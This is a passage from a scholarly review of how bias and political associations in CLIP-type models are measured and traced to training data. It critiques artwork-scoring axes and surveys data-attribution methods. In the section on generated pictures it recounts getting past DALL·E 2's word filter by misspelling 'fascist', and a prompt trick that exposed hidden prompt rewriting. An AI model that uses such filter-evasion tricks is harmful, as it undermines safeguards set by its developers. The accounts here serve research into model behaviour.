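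The same data gives different results when models are judged by accuracy on the worst-served group. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models on whether a celebrity's hair was blond, and recorded accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender that each model classified least accurately, usually blond men. Models trained on DFN-5B did best, averaging 86.2 percent. Worst-group accuracy tended to be higher in models with more training data (a correlation of 0.57) and more parameters (0.48). But in 16 of the 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model did worse.

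A model can evidently identify blond men accurately and still associate men and women with different words. Wang and colleagues increased the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples, which narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups but did not reduce the models' preference for one gender or their association of occupations with gender.

Even a reliable measurement of a pretrained model may not predict how a system built on it behaves. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the amount of bias varied between regions of CLIP's embedding space, so the measured bias depended on which images the researchers used. The ranking of CLIP models by bias before adaptation also poorly predicted their ranking afterwards. The paper's explanation is that different image encoders end up with similar representations once developers adapt them to the same language model.

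## Inferring a training set's influence from the finished model

Girrbach and colleagues could compare a CLIP model's associations with its training data because LAION-400M is public. Outsiders cannot do the same for OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP, whose training data are not public. Some scholars of art and media therefore infer what the training data were like from how the finished model behaves. These inferences are reliable only to the extent that the scholars can rule out other explanations for the behavior, including the wording of their own queries.

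### Placing artworks on an axis

Boisnard compared OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model with the same encoder design (ViT-L/14) trained on LAION-2B, and a large SigLIP model trained on WebLI, a private Google collection. His 301 artworks date from the fifteenth to the twentieth century and include some non-Western works. To place an artwork $x$ on a political axis, he subtracted one text similarity from another:

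$$
a(x) = s(x, \text{“political engaged”}) - s(x, \text{“apolitical neutral”})
$$

The method builds on research on word vectors, in which the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", so the difference between two vectors can represent a direction of meaning. For one photograph of an African mask, OpenAI's CLIP produced a cosine similarity of 0.1365 with "political engaged" and 0.1392 with "apolitical neutral". Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of −0.0027, which places the photograph slightly on the apolitical side.

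Five further axes used longer lists of words. One ran from "aesthetic, decorative, formal, timeless, universal" to "colonialism, domination, exoticism, exploitation, otherness".

| Measurement | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the "engaged" side | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |
| Lowest and highest political score | −0.032, +0.027 | −0.146, +0.019 | −0.039, +0.052 |
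| Works on the "colonial" side | 69.6% | 81.8% | 9.2% |
| Works on the "subversion" side of an institution–subversion axis | 74.9% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
| Average standard deviation of scores over all axes | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.014 |

The gap on the colonial axis was 72.6 percentage points. The models also scored the masks differently. In SigLIP, African masks had the two highest political scores and took four of the top ten places. In OpenAI's CLIP, all 15 photographs of masks had negative scores, and one had the fourth-lowest score of any work.

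Boisnard suggests that WebLI's captions often describe African art in terms of colonialism, resistance and identity, and Western art in terms of form and technique. If so, SigLIP would associate African masks with politics whatever they look like. He claims only that a model's scores can lead users to see a work as political, not that any model understands politics.

### Two concepts

Boisnard uses the term "computational latent politicization" for the process by which political categories form in an embedding space, without anyone intending to encode them, because some kinds of image appear with political language more often than others. He calls the result an example of "emergent bias", meaning entangled associations that he says can't be traced to the statistics of the data and can be revealed only by comparing models. He distinguishes this from statistical bias, such as having too few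 pictures of a group, and from normative bias, a departure from an ethical standard.

A model could plausibly become politicized without anyone intending it, since contrastive training picks up any regular link between images and words. The case for a separate, emergent kind of bias is weaker. Two models would also disagree if their training data had different statistics, so disagreement cannot show that a bias goes beyond the statistics. Boisnard's own explanation of the masks is statistical, based on which words appear in captions.

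Boisnard also writes that emergent bias cannot be corrected without changing a model's architecture. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues weakened associations between gender and occupations by changing only the training pairs. Their result does not refute Boisnard, because he regards biases about social groups as more traceable than the ones he has in mind. But he gives no evidence that changing the training pairs would fail to weaken political associations.

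Any two phrases define an axis, and every image gets a score on it, so an axis also does not show that a category is important in the model. Showing that political engagement is especially salient would require comparing the spread of scores on this axis with the spread on axes made from arbitrary phrases.

### Where zero lies

Boisnard's percentages depend on treating zero as the boundary between the two poles. Let $r$ and $l$ be the vectors of the right-hand and left-hand phrases, $m$ the average vector of all 301 artworks, and $e$ the difference between one artwork's vector and that average. The score then has two parts:

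$$
a(x) = m\cdot(r-l) + e\cdot(r-l)
$$

The first part, which reflects how well each phrase fits pictures of art in general, is the same for every artwork. It can therefore move the whole collection across zero without changing the order of the works. If "apolitical neutral" were replaced by a synonym whose cosine with every picture was 0.005 lower, two of the 15 masks would move to the engaged side in OpenAI's CLIP. A reduction of 0.03 would move all of them.

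In a perfect model, a score of zero would mean that the picture is equally likely under both captions. By the PMI result, the score divided by the temperature would be the logarithm of how much more likely the picture is under one caption than under the other. At a temperature of 0.01, a score of −0.0027 would mean that the mask is 1.3 times as likely under "apolitical neutral". But hardly anyone captions a picture "apolitical neutral", so the score depends on what the model has learned about the separate words. In captions for clothes and furniture, for example, "neutral" usually means beige or grey.

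A small shift in all the scores can change the percentages greatly. On the subversion axis, SigLIP's scores had a standard deviation of 0.013. If they follow a bell curve, lowering them all by 0.014 would cut the share on the subversive side from 86 to 50 percent. SigLIP's 9.2 percent on the colonial axis could come from a similar shift. Boisnard suggests instead that WebLI may contain little postcolonial criticism. That is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that its captions describe African art in terms of colonialism.

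Another of his axes runs from darkness to brightness, which can be measured in the pixels. OpenAI's CLIP put 97.7 percent of the works on the bright side and SigLIP put 77.2 percent, but these figures are little evidence of how many are bright. The rankings are more informative. OpenAI's CLIP ranked Joseph Kosuth's neon works, photographed against black, among the brightest. Boisnard concludes that it had linked the word "neon" with light and was not measuring the brightness of the image. He considers SigLIP better at judging brightness because it ranked works by Rembrandt among the darkest, but his list also shows that it ranked Rembrandt's dark *Anatomy Lesson* third brightest.

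The disagreement about the masks is better evidence than the percentages, because rankings within a model do not depend on where zero lies. But the masks' scores in OpenAI's CLIP run from −0.028 to −0.001, nearly half the range of the whole collection, so a mask's score evidently depends heavily on which mask it is and how it was photographed.

### Spread and coherence

Boisnard also calls the LAION model "entropic" because its scores vary most, SigLIP "semiotic" because its scores vary least and seem coherent to him, and OpenAI's CLIP "institutional" because it seems to follow the hierarchies of Western museums.

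The variance of a model's scores does not measure its coherence. Temperatures have a larger standard deviation in Fahrenheit than in Celsius, but a Fahrenheit thermometer is no less consistent. Likewise, if one model's scores were three times another's, both would rank every artwork identically. A model that gave every work the same score would have zero variance but could not distinguish one work from another.

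The distance between the two phrases also affects the spread of the scores. If their vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the difference between them has a length of 0.45. At a cosine of 0.6, the length is 0.89. A model that places the phrases further apart can therefore produce scores with twice the spread, even if it arranges the artworks in the same way.

SigLIP makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair, which adds another difference in scale. Subtracting one similarity from another cancels its learned bias but not its learned scale. Multiplying each model's scores by its own learned scale (one divided by the temperature, for CLIP) would put them all in units of pointwise mutual information (PMI). To test coherence itself, one could reword the phrases in ten ways and check how much the order of the artworks changes.

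A similar problem affects Boisnard's maps of the embedding space, from which he concludes that Picasso's works are drawn towards African masks but not the reverse. The cosine similarity between a Picasso and a mask is the same in both directions, so they can differ only in how highly each ranks among the other's neighbours. A mask's nearest neighbours may simply be some of the other 14 masks. He made the maps with t-SNE, which preserves local neighbourhoods but distorts larger distances, and treats them only as a guide.

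### Data, loss or wording

The masks reverse between OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP, which differ in loss, training procedure and data. The comparison between OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP is less confounded because they share an encoder design and a type of loss, though different groups trained them. Boisnard acknowledges that "we cannot isolate the respective contribution of each factor" without access to the closed data or controlled experiments.

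He also concedes that his words for the poles reflect his own assumptions and that other words would probably give different results. He sees this as further support for his view that closeness in the space is not a stable measure of meaning. It does support that view, but it undermines his more specific conclusions about WebLI and OpenAI's data, because a result is weak evidence about the training set if a synonym can reverse it.

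### Searching a museum for the past

In *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, Offert (2023) studied what OpenAI's CLIP had learned about the past. The training images are secret, so he ran searches in which CLIP ranked pictures from a known collection, the Museum of Modern Art's in New York. He calls this method "attribution by proxy".

The query "images of the Holocaust" returned US Army photographs historically connected with it. It also returned photographs of a 1960s war film set, volcanic lava and several pairs of shoes, which have no historical link to the Holocaust but could recall how people have pictured it. Offert concludes that CLIP has absorbed this visual language, including its metaphors. Every result was a black-and-white photograph, which he sees as a sign that the model ties the past to the media that recorded it.

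The PMI result predicts such a tie. Most photographs from the 1930s and 1940s are black and white, so a lack of colour is evidence for captions about that period, just as grass is evidence for "brown bear". But the museum's holdings could produce the same result. If four fifths of its photographs were black and white, ten picked at random would all be black and white about 11 percent of the time. Offert does not report the proportion. One could compare these results with those for an unrelated query, or convert a set of colour photographs to black and white and measure how far each moves towards "the Holocaust".

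### Generated pictures and blocked words

Offert's other method, "generative attribution", uses pictures from image generators that depend on CLIP. In 2022, DALL·E 2 rejected his prompt "a color photo of a fascist parade, 1935". When he misspelt "fascist" as "facist", it produced a mass rally with red flags, in the subdued colours of early Kodachrome film. He had not asked for that film, and he found the period look hard to remove in either DALL·E 2 or Stable Diffusion without adding many keywords.

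The prompt asked for a colour photograph from 1935, so a period look is a reasonable response. His difficulty in removing that look is better evidence that the generators associate the period with its media. But the generators also learned from their own training images, so the pictures cannot show how much of this association comes from CLIP.

The same model produced the scene when the word was misspelled with one letter missing, so the refusal occurred because OpenAI had blocked the word, and the model still had the relevant associations. If the training data had lacked the necessary images, changing the spelling would not have helped. OpenAI has since closed this loophole.

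Other failures are harder to explain. The prompt "Tank Man, 1989" refers to the photograph of a man standing in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square, but DALL·E 2 drew a soldier looking proudly at a tank. For the ancient sculpture *Laocoön and His Sons*, which shows a father and his sons in agony, it drew a serene Black family. Offert concludes that fascism is at once censored, confined to old media and erased from the record. But a wrong picture does not show whether the original was missing from the training data, had been removed by a filter, or was there but the model had not learned to connect it with its name.

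A model's pictures may also reflect hidden changes to the prompt. Offert himself attributes the Black family to OpenAI's attempt to make its pictures more diverse. In *A sign that spells*, Offert and Phan (2024) describe how an outsider, Andy Baio, discovered the method on the day OpenAI announced the change. He prompted DALL·E 2 with only "a sign that spells", and the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". OpenAI had apparently been adding such words to some users' prompts, and the unfinished sentence made the model print them on the signs. An observer who knew only the original prompts might have concluded that the training data had become more balanced.

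### Studying the model along with the pictures

Offert and Phan argue that criticism should now focus more on the model than on the data set, because a model's design also contributes to its faults and data sets have become too large to inspect. They point out that critics of LAION found offensive images with a search tool that itself runs on CLIP. Such a search finds what CLIP associates with a word, which may differ from what the data contain. However, Girrbach and colleagues later labelled the people in nearly all of LAION-400M, so size alone does not prevent a count. They too needed a CLIP-type model as a classifier.

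Impett and Offert (2023), in *There Is a Digital Art History*, argue that analysing pictures with a CLIP-type model also requires studying the model. In one example, they collected 10,000 Street View images of Paris at regular intervals and mapped each image's similarity to "A photo of Paris". Landmarks and the grand boulevards of the centre scored highest, and the outskirts scored much lower. The parts most similar to Los Angeles were also on the outskirts.

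This test has an advantage over the political axis because the right answer is known. Every picture shows Paris, so differences in score reflect what CLIP associates with the word "Paris", which is probably what people photograph and caption there. Some of the variation may still come from the Street View images themselves, for example because some were taken indoors.

Impett and Offert plotted 1,000 works from the Art Institute of Chicago by their similarity to "naked" on one axis and "nude" on the other. Most lay near a diagonal, because pictures that scored high on one word usually scored high on the other. Jules Joseph Lefebvre's reclining *Odalisque* fell on the "nude" side of the diagonal, while Ferdinand Hodler's *Day (Truth)* and many classical male sculptures fell on the "naked" side. These placements do not fit the art historian Kenneth Clark's distinction, in which nakedness implies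 embarrassment and the nude is a balanced and confident body.

Keeping the two similarities separate preserves information that is lost when one is subtracted from the other. A picture with cosines of 0.30 and 0.29 fits both words well, and one with cosines of 0.11 and 0.10 fits neither, yet the difference is the same. Comparing each work with the trend in the collection also avoids an arbitrary zero point.

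In *Vector Media*, a 2025 conference talk, Impett and Offert call the mapping from training data to model "messy and indirect" and propose studying embedding spaces alongside data sets. Their examples show how to describe what a model associates with a word, but tracing an association to its source still requires the data or an experiment.

### Better comparisons

One improvement that requires no access to training data is to compare two groups of pictures within each model instead of counting how many score above zero. For the masks, one could adapt the score that Girrbach and colleagues used for women and men by subtracting the average political score of the other works from that of the masks, then dividing by the standard deviation of all scores. The subtraction cancels any amount that a change of wording adds equally to every score, and the division cancels any factor by which a model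 stretches them all. Ghate and colleagues used a similar measure. Boisnard has published his raw data, so others could calculate this score for his artworks.

*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026), a paper on image generation, takes similar precautions. It compares images only within the same ImageNet category, because categories have different baselines, and divides the differences by their standard deviation. It interprets the results only as contrasts between particular prompts, not as general measures of an attribute.

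Researchers can also vary the words and images that define a concept. Ghate and colleagues replaced the standard words and images for "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with ones that people had rated. The share of tests with an association of at least 0.2 in the expected direction rose only from 67.9 to 70.2 percent. But the models associated pleasantness more with young people in text-only tests and more with old people in image-only tests. Conclusions about a model's associations with age therefore depend on which encoder researchers test.

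It is better still to compare models that differ only in their data. Public ViT-L/14 models have been trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B, DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, so one could run Boisnard's artworks through all of them without any new training. If the masks moved up or down the ranking from one model to the next, data would be a more likely cause than it is in his comparison with SigLIP. Ghate and colleagues' regression on associations with pleasantness supports this expectation. One could isolate the effect of SigLIP's loss with pairs of models like those of Ghosh and colleagues, who trained CLIP and SigLIP on the same images and captions.

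Ideally, researchers would train several models on each data set. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports that rankings of which training images mattered differed between image generators trained from different random starting points. The generators are not CLIP-type models, but the result is a reason for caution about relying on one model per data set.

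### Estimating the influence of each training pair

If the training data are available, data attribution offers a more direct test. It estimates how a model's output would change if particular training examples were missing. Let $f$ be the output of interest and $w_i$ the weight of training pair $i$, which is normally 1. Removing a set of pairs $S$ then changes the output by approximately

$$
\Delta f \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}
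$$

If three pairs have derivatives of 0.004, 0.003 and −0.002, removing all three should lower the output by 0.005. Removing only the third would raise the output, because that pair was lowering it.

*TRAK* (2023) tested such estimates on CLIP models trained on COCO's captioned photographs. For each of 100 new image-caption pairs, it removed the 400 training pairs that its method rated most helpful, less than half a percent of the data, and retrained the model from scratch, averaging the results over ten runs. The cosine similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space instead lowered it by only 0.11.

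The most similar training examples are often not the ones that matter most. For one test pair, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear that had weakened the association between the pair's image and caption. Another pair showed giraffes but did not name them. Its most helpful training captions contained the phrase "a couple of animals", and their pictures did not necessarily show giraffes. *GUDA* (2026) and *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) report the same problem in image generators, where similarity searches return plausible pictures but predict the effect of removing data less well. Explaining a model's behaviour by looking up similar pictures in LAION has this problem too.

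In contrastive training, each image-caption pair also supplies mismatches for the rest of its batch, which makes its influence harder to estimate. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) separately estimates a pair's influence as a match and as a source of mismatches. A beach picture captioned "surfboard" raises that word's similarity to beaches and lowers its similarity to ski slopes.

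Its tests are not very convincing. The researchers removed a random tenth of the pairs used to fine-tune CLIP on food photographs, and the estimated model scored 84.87 percent while a retrained one scored 84.93 percent. But retraining without the most valuable or the most harmful tenth also gave about 84.8 percent, so an estimate that ignored which pairs were missing could also have matched the retrained model's score. The printed formula for the second role also inverts a fraction, giving the most weight to the mismatches that should matter least.

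Newer methods calculate the derivatives exactly by working backwards through every step of training. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save only some states and recompute the others when needed. They used this method to choose training pairs for CLIP on the smallest version of DataComp. At each step, they estimated whether an extra copy of each pair would raise or lower the error on sample tasks, then added or removed copies of some pairs accordingly. This improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on no selection.

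*MAGIC* (2025) applies exact derivatives to individual predictions. Its estimates match the results of retraining almost perfectly, while older estimates often match poorly, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026). But MAGIC needs a separate pass back through the whole of training for each prediction. Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by measuring combinations of predictions, and tested their method on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

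Boisnard's question concerns a single number, the average political score of 15 masks. That number depends smoothly on the embeddings, so one backward pass could estimate how much every training pair raised or lowered it. If his explanation is right, pairs that show African art with political captions should have large positive derivatives. The pass would take several times as much compute as training the model. A new model would probably have to be trained for it, because Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gives infinite or useless derivatives.

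Such a result would identify the pairs but not which parts of them mattered. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, trace influence to phrases and regions within each training example. They worked with models that generate text, and found that removing the image from a question could nearly reverse the ranking of influential examples. For image generators, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained an embedding to imitate a slow attribution method, which lets them search for the LAION images that influenced a Stable Diffusion picture in seconds. Their method could be used on an open model to test Offert's claim about period photographs.

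All of these methods need the training data. For OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP, only the companies that hold the data could run them.
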